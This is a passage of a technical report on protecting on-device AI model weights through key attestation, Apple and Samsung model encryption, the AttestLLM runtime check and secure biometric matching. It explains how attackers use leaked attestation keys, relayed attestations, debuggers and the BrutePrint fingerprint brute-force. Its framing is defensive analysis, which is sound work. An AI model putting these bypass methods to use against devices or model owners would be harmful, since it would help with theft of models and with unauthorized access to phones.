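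To protect the weights as well, the software that unwraps the model key has to keep the key inside an isolated environment and run the network there. Most app developers can't move their model into the secure world on their own, because the phone maker controls which trusted applications run there.

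## Checking a device before releasing the key

Before a server wraps a model key for a phone, it needs evidence that the private key needed to unwrap it is in the phone's secure hardware and not on an attacker's laptop. Key attestation provides this evidence and describes the software the phone started with. The server checks both before it releases the model key.

### The exchange

For the Android app with the 2 GB model, the exchange goes as follows.

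1. The app asks for the model. The server replies with a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once and only for a few minutes.
2. The app passes the challenge to Keystore when it asks for its device key pair. KeyMint makes the pair and signs a certificate containing the public key, the challenge, the key's permitted uses and the state of the phone.
3. The app sends the server this certificate and the chain above it. Each certificate in the chain vouches for the key that signed the next one, starting from a root that belongs to Google.
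4. The server verifies the signatures, compares the root with its own copy of Google's, and looks up every certificate in Google's revocation list.
5. The server compares the contents of the phone's certificate with its own requirements.
6. If everything matches, the server wraps the model key with the public key in that certificate and sends the result to the phone.

Each check stops a different attack.

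| The server checks that | Attack prevented |
|---|---|
| The challenge is the one it just sent | Reusing a certificate from before the phone was tampered with |
| The chain starts at Google's root | Signing with the software attestation key in Android's source code, which anyone can copy |
| No certificate in the chain is on the revocation list | Signing with an attestation key known to have leaked |
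| The key is in a TEE or StrongBox | Keeping the private key in ordinary memory and copying it |
| The hardware created the key itself | Importing a key of which the attacker has a copy |
| The bootloader is locked and the boot state is verified | Starting the phone with a modified kernel |
| The patch level is recent | Using old firmware with a published flaw |
| The app's name and signing certificate are right | Using an altered app that saves the model key |

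Step 6 wraps the model key with the attested public key, so an attacker cannot pass the checks with one key and receive the model key under another.

Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers not to run these checks on the phone, where a compromised system could fake the result. It also warns that an attacker with a genuine hardware signing key can extend the chain with a certificate for a key on a laptop, containing any description they like. All the signatures would still be valid, so the server should trust only the description nearest the root and use the public key from that same certificate.

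The app's name is weaker evidence than the rest of the attestation. Android supplies it to KeyMint, so an attacker who controls the kernel can substitute another app's name. The bootloader supplies the lock and boot state before Android runs.

### A key, an app and a device

Android key attestation is mainly proof about a key. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, it should establish whether secure hardware holds a key pair and what limits apply to its use. The same certificate also contains facts about the phone. Because the certificate includes a public key, a server can bind a secret directly to that key. Samsung offers developers a key server that uses attestation in this way.

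Play Integrity is a Google service that checks the app and the device on the developer's behalf. The app requests a token, and the developer's server gets back a verdict. Google's *Integrity verdicts* lists what the verdict covers: whether the app matches the version on Google Play, whether the user got it from there, and how far to trust the device. On Android 13 and later, the device part has three main labels:

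- "Basic" requires an attestation that leads to Google's root. The bootloader may be unlocked.
- "Device" requires a locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's version of Android.
- "Strong" also requires security updates from the last year for every part of the system.

A Play Integrity verdict contains no public key, but the app can include a hash of the device's public key in its request, and Google returns that hash in the verdict. The server can then confirm that a recognised app on a certified phone sent the key, but it still relies on the app's code for the claim that the private key is in secure hardware. Play Integrity works better as a second check on the app, alongside key attestation.

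The Play Integrity API also has a default quota of 10,000 requests a day, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, though developers on Google Play can ask to raise it. At the default rate, checking ten million phones once would take almost three years. The same page says Google may issue temporary verdicts based on other signals when hardware-backed ones are unavailable. Accepting these verdicts is sensible for keeping users logged in, but less so for releasing a model.

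Apple's equivalent, App Attest, is mainly proof about an app. The Secure Enclave creates a signing key, and Apple's servers certify it. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* gives the value that the certificate must contain, where ‖ means joining two pieces of data:

nonce = SHA256(authenticator data ‖ SHA256(challenge))

The authenticator data includes a hash of the app's identifier, a hash of the public key and a counter, so one number ties the app and the key to the server's challenge. The app can later use the same key to sign its requests, which Apple then calls assertions. The counter goes up with each assertion, so the server can reject a replay. Newer fields give the app's version and how it reached the device, such as through the App Store or as a development build.

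The App Attest key can sign but can't decrypt, so a server can't encrypt a model key to it. The app can create a second Secure Enclave key for key agreement and send its public half in an assertion. As with Play Integrity, the server must then trust the app's code about where that second key is stored.

| | Proof about the key | Proof about the app | Proof about the device | Can it bind a model key? |
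|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | Hardware level and permitted uses | Name and signer, as Android reports them | Lock, boot state, patch level | Yes, directly |
| Play Integrity | None | Match with Google Play | One to three labels | No, it returns a verdict |
| App Attest | Signing key in the Secure Enclave | Identifier, version, distribution route | Genuine Apple hardware | Only through a second key that the app vouches for |

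### Leaked keys and borrowed phones

All of this assumes that attestation keys stay secret, but many have leaked. Barnes and Willden (2019), in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, explain that makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a batch key from Google in each phone at manufacture. *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026), by Guardsquare, a company that sells app protection, describes the two most common ways the keys leak. Some phone makers released firmware packages containing the keys, along with what was needed to decrypt them. In other cases, attackers used a flaw in a phone's TEE to extract the keys. The keys then circulate online in files called keyboxes. Widevine, Google's video copy protection, uses the same word for its own device keys.

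A leaked attestation key lets a rooted phone present another device's credentials. Software on the rooted phone intercepts the attestation request before it reaches the secure hardware and signs a reply that describes a locked, healthy phone. The attacker can make the supposedly hardware-backed key pair in ordinary memory and certify it with the leaked key. Until Google revokes the leaked key, every check passes and the server releases the model key, without the attacker having to break into the phone's secure world.

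Guardsquare also reports a newer technique, in which a phone forwards its attestation requests over the internet to another phone. In one version, the remote phone holds a leaked key and answers requests from many other phones. Nobody posts the key publicly, so Google is less likely to find it. In the other version, a flaw in the remote phone's startup code makes it report a locked bootloader while it runs modified software, so its secure hardware signs a false statement with a valid key.

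An attacker might also relay requests to an honest phone and reuse its verdict. Google calls this "proxying" and advises developers not to cache verdicts because caching makes it easier. If the server sends its secret to whoever presents a good verdict, the attacker's computer will receive it. The server can instead wrap the secret to an attested key, sending 256 bytes that only the honest phone can unwrap, so the attacker still has to make that phone do it. Wrapping the secret this way doesn't help if the attacker controls the phone.

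### Revocation, and keys that expire

Google's revocation list gives the serial numbers of bad attestation certificates, usually with a reason such as a compromised key or a software flaw. Servers download the list and refresh it at intervals that Google sets. Google says it typically adds a leaked key to the list within several days of the leak's discovery. It can take longer if revocation would affect many phones, or if Google can give the affected phones new keys first.

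A delay of several days in revoking a key is tolerable when banning cheaters from a game, but much worse when protecting a shared model, because one successful exchange is enough to lose the model and later revocation doesn't bring it back. The time before discovery also counts, and only the group using the key knows how long that was. Guardsquare recommends that servers watch for misuse themselves, for instance by checking whether a key that belongs to one manufacturer's phones appears on another's.

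Google designed Remote Key Provisioning, described in *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022), to eliminate keys worth leaking. Each phone generates its own permanent key pair, and the factory collects only the public key and sends it to Google. Once the phone is online, it generates attestation keys and signs a request for certificates with its permanent private key. Google checks the request against the public key from the factory and issues certificates that generally last up to two months. Each app gets a different attestation key, and the Google server that identifies the phone has no access to those keys, so Google can't trace them back to the device.

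A factory therefore has no private key to lose, and Google can revoke one phone without affecting a whole batch. Google can also refuse new certificates to phones with known-compromised software, so those phones should be without valid certificates within about two months. But the phone still reports its own boot state, and Guardsquare found that some phones with Remote Key Provisioning have the same kind of startup flaw that lets a modified phone pass as locked.

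The change has been slow. In 2022 Google planned to require the new system from Android 13, but its current guide lists support as optional under Android 15. Only phones that launch with Android 16 have to use it exclusively. Refusing all factory-installed keys would shut out many older phones, but a server that accepts them remains exposed to leaked keys.

In May 2025, Google's Play Integrity began to require hardware-backed evidence for every device label on Android 13 and later, and added the one-year update rule to "strong". In February 2026, Google began issuing certificates under a new root to phones with Remote Key Provisioning, which were due to use only that root by 10 April. Bayton's *Key attestation root certificate change* points out that a server without the new root now rejects most modern Android phones. The server also needs the old root, because phones with factory keys will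 keep using it.

The signatures may need to change again. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting website certificate authorities that use the P-256 elliptic curve, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, reports that Google didn't explain why it singled out P-256. A day earlier, US agencies had warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, while a senior British official said there was no immediate threat.

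That announcement is about websites, but attestation uses the same curve, P-256, both for the attestation keys that Remote Key Provisioning issues and for App Attest's keys. Anyone who could work out a P-256 private key from its public key could forge a phone's attestation statements without touching the phone. Google's new attestation root already uses a larger curve, P-384, and Google plans to add a key that resists quantum computers. Simons (2026), in *First Google and US govt, now GrapheneOS isn’t playing around with security*, reports that an update to Android 17 added startup checks with quantum-resistant signatures, which the Pixel 11's hardware supports.

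### What the owner does next

An attestation describes the phone at one moment, and some of its information is older. The boot state, for example, records how the phone started and doesn't change if an attacker takes over the kernel an hour later.

Maar's exploits gained root without altering anything the startup code checks. While the July 2026 firmware was new, the phones he compromised would probably have met every requirement in the exchange, including a recent patch level. KeyMint would have correctly certified a key as hardware-backed even though the attacker controlled the phone's kernel.

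An owner can also pass the check with an unmodified phone and attack later, since the wrapped model key and the device key both stay on the phone. The server can require a fresh attestation before it releases the next version of the model, but it can't take back a version it has already released.

More frequent checks would shorten how long a compromised phone keeps receiving new models, but an attacker can copy plaintext weights in seconds or minutes. More fundamentally, attestation covers the rules for using a key but not what happens to the data the key decrypts. An ordinary app can therefore pass every check and still expose the weights. To release the key only to isolated software, the server would need an attestation that identifies that software.

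### Phones that fail

Strict checks turn away honest customers. Google estimated that its one-year update rule would reduce the number of "strong" responses by about 14.5% on average. Most owners of the affected phones would have done nothing wrong, and many couldn't fix the problem because their phone's maker no longer supplied updates. Bennett (2025) announced in *Changes to Google Play strong integrity for Android 13 or above* that Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage staff phones, would delay enforcing the new rule until 30 September 2025.

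The rule is also less strict for older Android versions. On Android 12 and earlier, "strong" requires only hardware-backed proof of how the phone started. A phone running Android 12 can therefore pass after three years without an update, while one running Android 13 fails if it is thirteen months behind. A developer can exclude such outdated phones by setting a minimum Android version, or by reading the patch level from key attestation and choosing a cut-off.

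Play Integrity's "device" label requires a certified manufacturer's version of Android, which excludes alternative operating systems. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, fails the test even with a locked bootloader. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reports the GrapheneOS developers' complaint that the checks exist to keep out competitors rather than to protect users. *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026) describes a similar dispute with a banking app that, according to GrapheneOS, blocks its users while still supporting Android 9, from 2018. GrapheneOS has an obvious interest here, but the comparison is fair, because a current system with a locked bootloader is probably a smaller risk to a model than a certified phone with years of unfixed flaws.

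A key attestation certificate identifies the key that verified the operating system, so a server can make exceptions for particular alternative systems by accepting their keys and rejecting everything else. The German interior ministry (BMI)'s guidelines for the country's digital wallet mention key attestation as a way to support versions of Android without Google's services.

Offline use is less of a problem if the server checks the phone only when it hands out a key. The phone is online at that point anyway, and afterwards it can unwrap the stored model key without a connection. Checking before every use would remove one of the main reasons to run a model on the phone and make the feature depend on somebody else's servers. Apple's service for attesting new keys can fail or time out, according to *Limitations of Apple DeviceCheck and Apple App Attest* by Approov, which has a competing product.

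### Checking the model instead of the phone

A device maker may also want to check the model, to ensure that its hardware runs only models it has approved. A reseller could replace the language model on a device with an unsafe one, and customers would blame the device maker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built AttestLLM, a system that checks the model while it runs.

Before the device ships, the maker hides a watermark in every layer of the network. It adjusts the layer's weights slightly so that a secret input produces an output from which a secret matrix can recover a chosen string of bits. For an original layer M, an adjusted layer M′, secret input a, matrix W and bits b, the adjustment minimises:

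|W(M′(a)) − b| + α‖M′ − M‖²

The first term embeds the watermark, and the second keeps the new weights close to the old ones. In tests on six models of 1 to 15 billion parameters, the watermark lowered average accuracy by at most 0.15%.

On the device, the model runs in the normal world. After every 100 tokens (word fragments) it generates, a protected virtual machine, whose memory Android can't read, picks a few layers at random. It copies them in, feeds them the secret inputs and checks the bits. If any bit is wrong, it stops the model and resets the device. Checking a few layers at a time keeps the cost down, but a partly altered model may get through for a while. With n layers, of which an attacker has changed t, and k layers checked in each of r rounds:

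probability of evasion = [C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)]^r

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from n. If an attacker changes four layers of a 36-layer model and each round checks four, the attacker has a 61% chance of evading one round. The chance of evading ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens, is 0.7%. An attacker who changed only one layer would evade ten rounds 31% of the time, but would almost certainly be caught within 100 rounds.

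On an eight-core Arm board, AttestLLM's checks added 9.3% to the time per token for models with 4-bit weights and 8.3% for models with 8-bit weights. Energy use rose by 7.3% and 7.0%, respectively. Running the whole network inside the TEE, one piece at a time, added 472.8% and 626.3% to the time. This comparison slightly favors AttestLLM, because running everything inside the TEE can also hide the weights, which AttestLLM leaves in ordinary memory. Zhang and colleagues also trust the operating system to report changes to the memory that holds the model. Their design suits a manufacturer worried about resellers who swap models, but its threat model excludes attackers who control the kernel, and they could copy the approved model while it passed every check.

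## Using the model encryption that Apple and Samsung provide

Apple and Samsung have both offered app developers ready-made model encryption. Apple's is part of Core ML, its framework for running models inside apps, and is still available. Samsung introduced a more elaborate scheme in 2021 and has since withdrawn it. Both companies took over delivering keys to phones. With either scheme, the plaintext weights end up in memory that the phone's main operating system controls.

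### From Xcode to a running model

In *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*, a talk for Apple's developer conference, Katti and Durant (2020) demonstrated the process with an app that recognises flowers.

1. The developer opens the model in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, and asks for an encryption key. Apple's servers generate the key, store it and send a copy back, which Xcode saves in a file next to the model. The key belongs to the developer's team, the account under which a company builds its apps.
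2. The developer adds an `--encrypt` flag and the location of the key file to the model's build settings, as Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* explains. Xcode compiles the model into the form that devices run, then encrypts the compiled version.
3. The user installs the app with the encrypted model inside. The phone doesn't have the key yet.
4. When the app first loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple's servers and stores it on the phone.
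5. Core ML decrypts the model in memory and runs it. The file in storage stays encrypted.
6. Later loads use the stored key, so they shouldn't need a connection.

Every copy of the app contains the same encrypted file, so every phone must receive the same model key, although a developer can generate a new one for each release. The operating system requests the key directly from Apple's servers, so the developer cannot withhold it from phones that are jailbroken or lack recent security patches.

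### Failures that developers report

The phone has to fetch the key when the app first loads the model, so a user who is offline then can't use the model. In *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, a developer asked whether the phone could fetch the key during installation, when it must be online anyway. It can't, but the app can load the model when the user first opens the app, which is usually soon after installation.

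The first load also depends on Apple's servers. *ML models failed to decrypt and load* describes a released app that suddenly could not get its key in July 2025, although nobody had changed the code. A second team had the same failure and suspected an outage at Apple because the problem was gone by the next day. That team said all its users were affected, which is odd if phones that have already stored the key never request it again. A developer who relies on this encryption should probably have a fallback even for existing users.

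Intel Macs seem to be unsupported. According to *Core ML model decryption on Intel chips* (2025), an encrypted model loaded on MacBook Airs with Apple's M2 and M4 chips but failed on a 2019 Intel one, with an error that the platform didn't support the operation. An unencrypted version of the model worked on the Intel machine. This is one developer's report, but the error message is explicit. Shipping an unencrypted copy for Intel Macs would defeat the purpose of encryption, since a thief could take that copy.

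Xcode's simulator, which imitates an iPhone on a Mac, apparently can't decrypt models either. The developer who reported this in *Reply to Local CoreML Model Encryption in Simulator* (2025) got around it by encrypting only the release version. Tests in the simulator then don't show whether decryption will work for customers, so the developer also has to test on real phones.

Another fault, which appears only after long use, stops encrypted models from loading. In June 2026 a developer reported, in *Encrypted CoreML model load failed with error*, that models on some devices would not load again until the user restarted the phone or reinstalled the app. The developer could reproduce the failure by opening the app, loading the model and forcing the app to close a few hundred times. Releasing the model before the app closed prevented the failure, but an app can't do this when it crashes. *CoreML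 model decryption fails after repeatedly loading the same model (iOS)* reported the same error code in June 2022.

A company that sells a model inside a software library for other companies' apps may not be able to use Apple's encryption. In *Bundle encrypted CoreML model within a third-party framework*, nick fio (2021) described an encrypted model that wouldn't load from such a library and asked whether the key had to belong to the library's maker or the app's. Katti and Durant advised choosing the team that builds the app, which suggests that the library's maker can't keep the key to itself.

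### The key, the weights and the use of the model

Without encryption, anyone can copy the compiled model out of an app's package and, with some reverse engineering, run it in another app on Apple devices. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, security consultant Pastuszak (2026) studied what an attacker could do with an encrypted model.

He found that Xcode encrypts the model with AES-128, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, so an attacker has to steal the key instead. The easiest place to steal it may be the developer's office. The file that Xcode saves contains the key, and Durant recommended sharing that file with colleagues through the team's key repository, so someone who copies it from there can get the key without attacking an iPhone.

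On the phone, Apple's copy protection system, FairPlay, handles key delivery and decryption. Pastuszak could see that the key request to Apple's servers includes a key identifier, the model's name and the developer's team, but Apple has heavily obfuscated the code that builds the request and the code that uses the stored key. He worked out how Xcode lays out the encrypted file but never recovered the key, so he couldn't decrypt the model.

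Without trying to break the encryption, he then attached a debugger, a tool for inspecting and controlling running software, to an app that had already loaded its model, and used it to run the model on inputs he chose. iOS normally blocks debuggers from attaching to App Store apps, so an attacker needs a phone without that restriction, such as a jailbroken one. Boot ROM flaws in some older iPhones let an attacker remove the restriction, whatever updates Apple releases.

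A developer therefore has three things to protect:

- **The key** decrypts every copy of the model file, on any computer. Pastuszak didn't get it.
- **The weights** let a thief run the model anywhere, study it and retrain it. He didn't get those either.
- **The use of the model** gives an attacker its answers, but only on a device where the app works. He did get this.

How much the last one matters depends on the model. If an app uses a model to detect fraud, an attacker who can query it at will can test which transactions it fails to flag. If the model's answers are themselves valuable, the attacker can collect as many as the phone can compute, and could train an imitation on them. The developer wouldn't notice, since the queries never leave the phone.

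An attacker may also be able to get the weights without the key. lifr0m's public tool, *mlmodel-decrypt*, is said to decrypt Core ML models from running apps, though it was tested on iOS 15.8.3, an old version. Pastuszak's failure is good evidence that the key isn't easy to find, but he was one researcher, and a well-funded competitor could keep trying for much longer.

### Samsung's keys and policies

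Samsung's scheme was called Knox ML Model Protection, after Knox, the company's security platform. It used TrustZone to guard its most important key and let the developer decide which apps could use a model.

Samsung's *Securing ML models* describes the keys. The model origin key is an elliptic-curve key pair on P-256. Samsung gave developers the public half inside an encryption tool for their own computers, and sent the private half only to a trusted application on the phone. For each model, the tool generated a random model root key and a random value called a salt, and derived two more keys from them:

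- model decryption key = HMAC-SHA256(root key; salt, constant A)
- model validation key = HMAC-SHA256(root key; salt, constant B)

The constants are fixed pieces of text that make the two keys different.

The tool encrypted the model with AES-256-GCM under the decryption key. It split large models into blocks so that the phone could decrypt several at once, and included each block's number in the tamper check so that the check would detect any reordering. It then encrypted the root key with the public origin key and stored the result in the same file.

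The file also contained a policy listing the apps that could use the model, by package name, developer key and minimum version. The minimum version let a developer block old releases with known flaws. According to Samsung's *Knox ML Encryption Tool Revision*, the list had to include a hash of each app's signing certificate from version 1.1 of the tool onward. This matters because an attacker can copy an app's name but can't sign the app with the developer's key. The tool used the validation key to compute an authentication code over the policy and the model's other details, so an attacker couldn't substitute a more permissive policy.

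On the phone, the process described in that document and in Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* went as follows.

1. Samsung's key server checked the phone through attestation, then sent the private origin key to the trusted application. The server encrypted it so that only a phone with a valid device root key could read it. This happened once per phone.
2. The app passed the encrypted model to the Knox ML Service, a Samsung system service, which checked the app against the policy.
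3. The trusted application decrypted the root key, verified the authentication code and derived the model decryption key.
4. The trusted application returned the model decryption key to the Knox ML Service, which decrypted the weights and passed them to the phone's accelerators.
5. The app sent its inputs to the service and received the answers.
6. At the end of the session, the service cleared the model from its memory. Copies in a graphics processor could survive for a while.

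The scheme's weak point is step 4, when the model key leaves the secure world. An attacker with kernel control could then read the key or the weights from the service's memory. They could also bypass the policy, because the service checks whether the app is on the permitted list, while the trusted application only verifies that the policy belongs to the model. The trusted application withholds its keys if the phone started with untrusted firmware. This would stop an owner who installed a modified system, but not one who used exploits like Maar's.

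The origin key is a larger risk. Since Samsung built the public half into the tool, many developers' models must have depended on the same private half, which Samsung sent to every phone that used the scheme. Anyone who extracted it from one phone's secure world could have decrypted all of those models. Wrapping each model key separately for each phone avoids this, but then the developer has to run a server. With Samsung's scheme, a developer could put the encrypted file on any public website.

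Samsung promised to protect the weights from all third-party apps, but warned that any app on the list of permitted apps could query the model freely. A developer who listed a partner's app was therefore trusting the partner with the use of the model, but not with its weights.

### Where the weights end up

Samsung's *Machine Learning and Neural Model encryption* promises that the phone never stores the unencrypted model. Apple makes much the same promise, since the decrypted model exists only in memory. Neither promise covers the model while it is in memory.

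The schemes differ in whose memory holds the decrypted weights. Samsung's service kept the weights away from the app, so a bug in the app wouldn't directly expose them. Apple's scheme probably puts them in the app's own memory. The error messages in nick fio's report and in *Encrypted CoreML model load fails with vague error* include a system function called `mremap_encrypted`, which suggests that iOS maps the encrypted file into the app's memory and decrypts it there.

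| | Apple's Core ML encryption | Samsung's Knox ML Model Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher for the model | AES-128 | AES-256-GCM |
| What guards the key on the phone | FairPlay | TrustZone, until the service needs the model key |
| Plaintext weights | Memory, probably the app's own | Memory of a Samsung system service, and the accelerators |
| Where the network runs | Main processor, graphics processor or Neural Engine (Apple's NPU) | Hardware accelerators, including graphics processors |
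| Who may use the model | Apps from the developer's own team | Apps named in the policy |
| Status in December 2026 | Available | Withdrawn |

Both schemes are practical because they use the ordinary accelerators, which can run an encrypted model at nearly full speed once it has loaded. But the weights then pass through processors that the main operating system manages.

### What developers can still use

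Samsung discontinued the scheme with Android 15 and Knox 3.11, according to its *End of support Knox ML Model Protection*. Samsung's *Knox SDK 3.11 release notes* (2025) date that version to February 2025. Samsung withdrew the encryption tool, removed the programming interface from Android 15 and advised developers to stop using it. Much of the documentation is still online, so the scheme is easy to mistake for a current product.

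Samsung's model encryption never covered many phones. The *Knox SDK frequently asked questions* list the Galaxy S10, S20 and S21 families, the Note10 and Note20, several early folding phones, and a few rugged phones and tablets. A listed device that still runs Android 14 or earlier may be able to open an encrypted model, but Samsung no longer fixes problems with the feature.

Google's AICore supplies models to Android apps, but it doesn't replace the model encryption that Apple and Samsung provide. Google's *NNAPI Migration Guide* describes it as a source of foundation models such as Gemini Nano, Google's small language model, and points developers with their own models to a separate runtime. That description doesn't establish whether AICore encrypts Gemini Nano's weights, where it would keep the key, or which memory holds the weights while the model runs. Anyone assessing a phone should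 treat these questions as open rather than assume that a system service protects the models it supplies. Android developers with their own models still have to wrap the key through Keystore and check the phone themselves.

Apple's encryption may not suit newer models. Apple's *Core ML* still includes encryption, but directs developers with the latest kinds of model to Core AI, a framework for iOS 27. Apple's *Core AI* doesn't list encryption among its topics. In *Meet Core AI*, Levine (2026) didn't mention it either, although he suggested using the framework for language models with up to 70 billion parameters, which are among the most expensive to develop.

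Adding encryption to Core AI would be awkward for a developer. The framework loads a model from a file, adapts it to the device and caches the result. A developer who encrypted the file would have to decrypt it before Core AI could load it, and would also have to protect the cached version. An app can delete that version, but Core AI would then have to adapt the model again, which Levine said can take significant time for very large models.

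## Running face and fingerprint matching inside secure hardware

Core ML decrypts a developer's model into memory that iOS controls, but iPhones with Face ID also recognise the owner's face using neural networks that iOS can't access. Many Android phones likewise match faces or fingerprints inside a TEE. Biometric matching is the best evidence that ordinary phones can run a neural network in secure hardware throughout the day, though it depends on conditions that other models may not meet.

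### A Face ID unlock

Apple (2026) describes the process in its *Apple Platform Security* guide.

1. The user lifts the phone or taps the screen. An infrared system called the TrueDepth camera looks for a face and checks that its eyes are open and directed at the phone.
2. The camera projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face and reads them to make a depth map. It also takes flat infrared images.
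3. The camera varies the order of these captures at random and projects a pattern specific to that phone, which makes it harder to fool with a recording. It sends the digitally signed sequence to the Secure Enclave.
4. The Secure Neural Engine, a protected neural processor, turns the images and depth maps into a mathematical representation of the face.
5. It compares this with the template, a set of representations that the enclave stored when the user set up Face ID. A separate network looks for photos and masks.
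6. If the face matches, the Face ID part of the enclave supplies a key that unwraps the keys to the user's files. The enclave discards the images.

The signature in step 3 should stop malware in iOS from substituting its own pictures. Because of step 6, malware that falsely reported a match to iOS would still lack the key to the most strongly protected files. An app that requests Face ID receives only a success or failure result.

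In the A11 to A13 chips, the enclave's own neural processor read data directly from memory, and a unit controlled by the enclave limited which addresses the processor could reach. Since the A14, the enclave has used the main Neural Engine in a secure mode instead. The enclave now encrypts memory with two temporary keys, one for its private data and one for data it shares with the Neural Engine. The Neural Engine can therefore process face data without access to the enclave's private data.

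Sharing one processor probably saves chip space, but the security of the face data then depends on a complete wipe between tasks. The design also shows that isolated software can use a commercial phone's main accelerator, as a protected language model would need to. Apple describes the secure mode only in connection with biometrics.

Apple trained the matching networks on more than a billion images. The guide doesn't give the networks' size or how much memory they use.

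### Matching on Android

Since Android 6, Google has required phone makers to handle fingerprint data inside the TEE. *InfinityGauntlet* (Chen, Yu and Zhai, 2023), a paper on fingerprint security, describes the usual stages. The sensor sends several raw images to the TEE over a serial link. A trusted application there removes fixed patterns, such as those caused by the screen's pixels, and checks that the finger looks alive. It then compares the result with the stored templates.

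Fingerprint matching doesn't necessarily use a neural network. Some phones may compare distinctive points found by SIFT, an older image-processing method. Apple's Touch ID maps the angles of the finger's ridges without using the Secure Neural Engine. Face matching is therefore the closer comparison for someone who wants to protect a neural network.

After a fingerprint matches, other parts of the phone need proof that the result came from the matcher. The fingerprint application therefore shares an HMAC key with KeyMint, which uses it to check the result. Android requires that this key never leave the TEE and that the phone generate a new one at each restart, so that nobody can replay an old result.

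Face matching also needs a protected camera. Android's *Face authentication HIDL*, a guide for phone makers, requires secure camera hardware for strong face authentication so that attackers can't inject images. On a phone with a single colour camera, Android may be allowed to read the frames, for instance to show a preview during set-up, but it must not be able to alter them. Android Central's *Why the Pixel 8's Face Unlock upgrade is a big deal* reports that the Pixel 8 reached the highest security class with one front camera and no extra sensors, which Google credited to advances in machine learning.

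### Android's strength classes

Android sorts biometric systems into three classes. The false acceptance rate is how often a phone accepts a random stranger. The spoof acceptance rate is how often it accepts a copy of the owner, such as a photo or a moulded fingerprint, and the imposter acceptance rate covers people who mimic the owner. Android's Compatibility Definition for version 17, the rulebook for phone makers, sets these limits:

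| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | Below 0.002% | Below 0.002% | Below 0.002% |
| Spoof and imposter acceptance | At most 30% | At most 20% | At most 7% |
| Matching in an isolated environment | Optional | Required | Required |
| What a match can unlock | The screen | The screen and apps | The screen, apps and Keystore keys |
| Longest time without a PIN or other screen-lock code | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |

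The isolated environment can be a TEE, a chip with a secure channel to it, or a protected virtual machine. For Class 2 and Class 3 biometrics, an attacker who controls the kernel must not be able to inject data to authenticate as the owner. Android's *Biometrics*, a page of implementation guidelines, also requires the phone to encrypt stored templates with a key known only to the TEE, and recommends tying each template to one user and one device.

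Measuring the spoof rate takes a lot of work. Under Android's test protocol for faces, testers first move the fake around the phone in steps of 10 degrees to find the position where it works best. They then enrol at least ten people and make at least ten attempts on each. For E enrolled people, U attempts on each, and Sᵢ successes against person i:

spoof acceptance rate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_E) / (E × U)

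Android recommends testing with enough attempts to get a margin of error of five percentage points, which takes about 32 hours with ten people. A phone that accepts 7% of fakes in testing could therefore have a true acceptance rate of 2% to 12%. An independent laboratory has to do the testing, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*.

Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that 7% is too lenient for a class once named "strong", and that about 1% would be more suitable. The criticism is reasonable because a thief can try more than one fake. But isolating the matcher wouldn't lower this rate, because a TEE doesn't make the network it runs more accurate.

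### A secret template and an honest decision

These designs protect the user's template and the decision to accept or reject. They don't depend on keeping the network secret. Publishing Apple's face-matching network might help an attacker design a better mask, but the attacker would still have to get that mask past the camera.

Unlike a shared model, a face template is different on every phone, so someone who breaks into one Secure Enclave gets only one person's face data. Owners also have little reason to attack their own phone's face matching, since it protects them. Years of reliable biometric matching are therefore only limited evidence about how well the same hardware would protect a model from a phone's owner.

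### An attack around the matcher

*BrutePrint* (Chen and He, 2023) demonstrates an attack that breaks into phones by repeatedly guessing fingerprints. A matcher accepts any print that is similar enough to the enrolled one. At a false acceptance rate of 1 in 50,000, an attacker needs about 50,000 guesses on average. A limit of five tries normally keeps the chance of success near 1 in 10,000, so the matcher's security depends heavily on that limit.

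The attack needed physical possession of the phone for some hours, a circuit board costing about $15, and a collection of other people's fingerprints. It didn't need root or any information about the owner. It exploited two kinds of weakness:

- The sensors on all eight Android and HarmonyOS phones tested sent their images unencrypted, so a board placed between the sensor and the processor could substitute its own. (HarmonyOS is Huawei's operating system.)
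- The limit on tries didn't count every guess. Phones take several images per try, and a transmission error could cancel a try after the phone had already compared some of them. Other phones went on matching during a lockout, and the timing revealed whether an image had matched.

Chen and He used a neural network to make fingerprint images from one kind of sensor look as if they came from another. On a OnePlus 7 Pro, 71% of 200 converted images that should have matched unlocked the phone. Another 1,000 converted images from other fingers never triggered the liveness check, while unconverted ones always caused an error.

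All eight phones allowed unlimited guesses. For six of them, Chen and He estimated the time to break in with this formula:

probability of success after t seconds = 1 − (1 − r × FAR)^(f × t)

Here r is the number of enrolled fingers, FAR the false acceptance rate and f the number of images submitted per second. The average time was 2.9 to 13.9 hours with one finger enrolled, and 40 minutes to 2.8 hours with the maximum number enrolled. The 13.9-hour figure assumes one image per second and a matcher exactly at Android's limit, so a more accurate matcher would take longer to defeat. These are estimates, but Chen and colleagues later reported a successful attack on the OnePlus in less than an hour.

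Nobody read a template or changed the code in the TEE, so the matcher's isolation held. The main weaknesses were outside the matcher. Images reached it over an unprotected wire, and on the OnePlus, an Android service outside the TEE counted the failed tries. The matcher also accepted the converted images as live and, on some phones, revealed its result through timing.

Two iPhones with Touch ID resisted the attack better. It raised their limit from 5 tries to 15, but Chen and He couldn't substitute images because Touch ID encrypts the link between the sensor and the enclave. Each sensor and its enclave get a shared key at the factory, and the main processor passes the data between them but can't read it.

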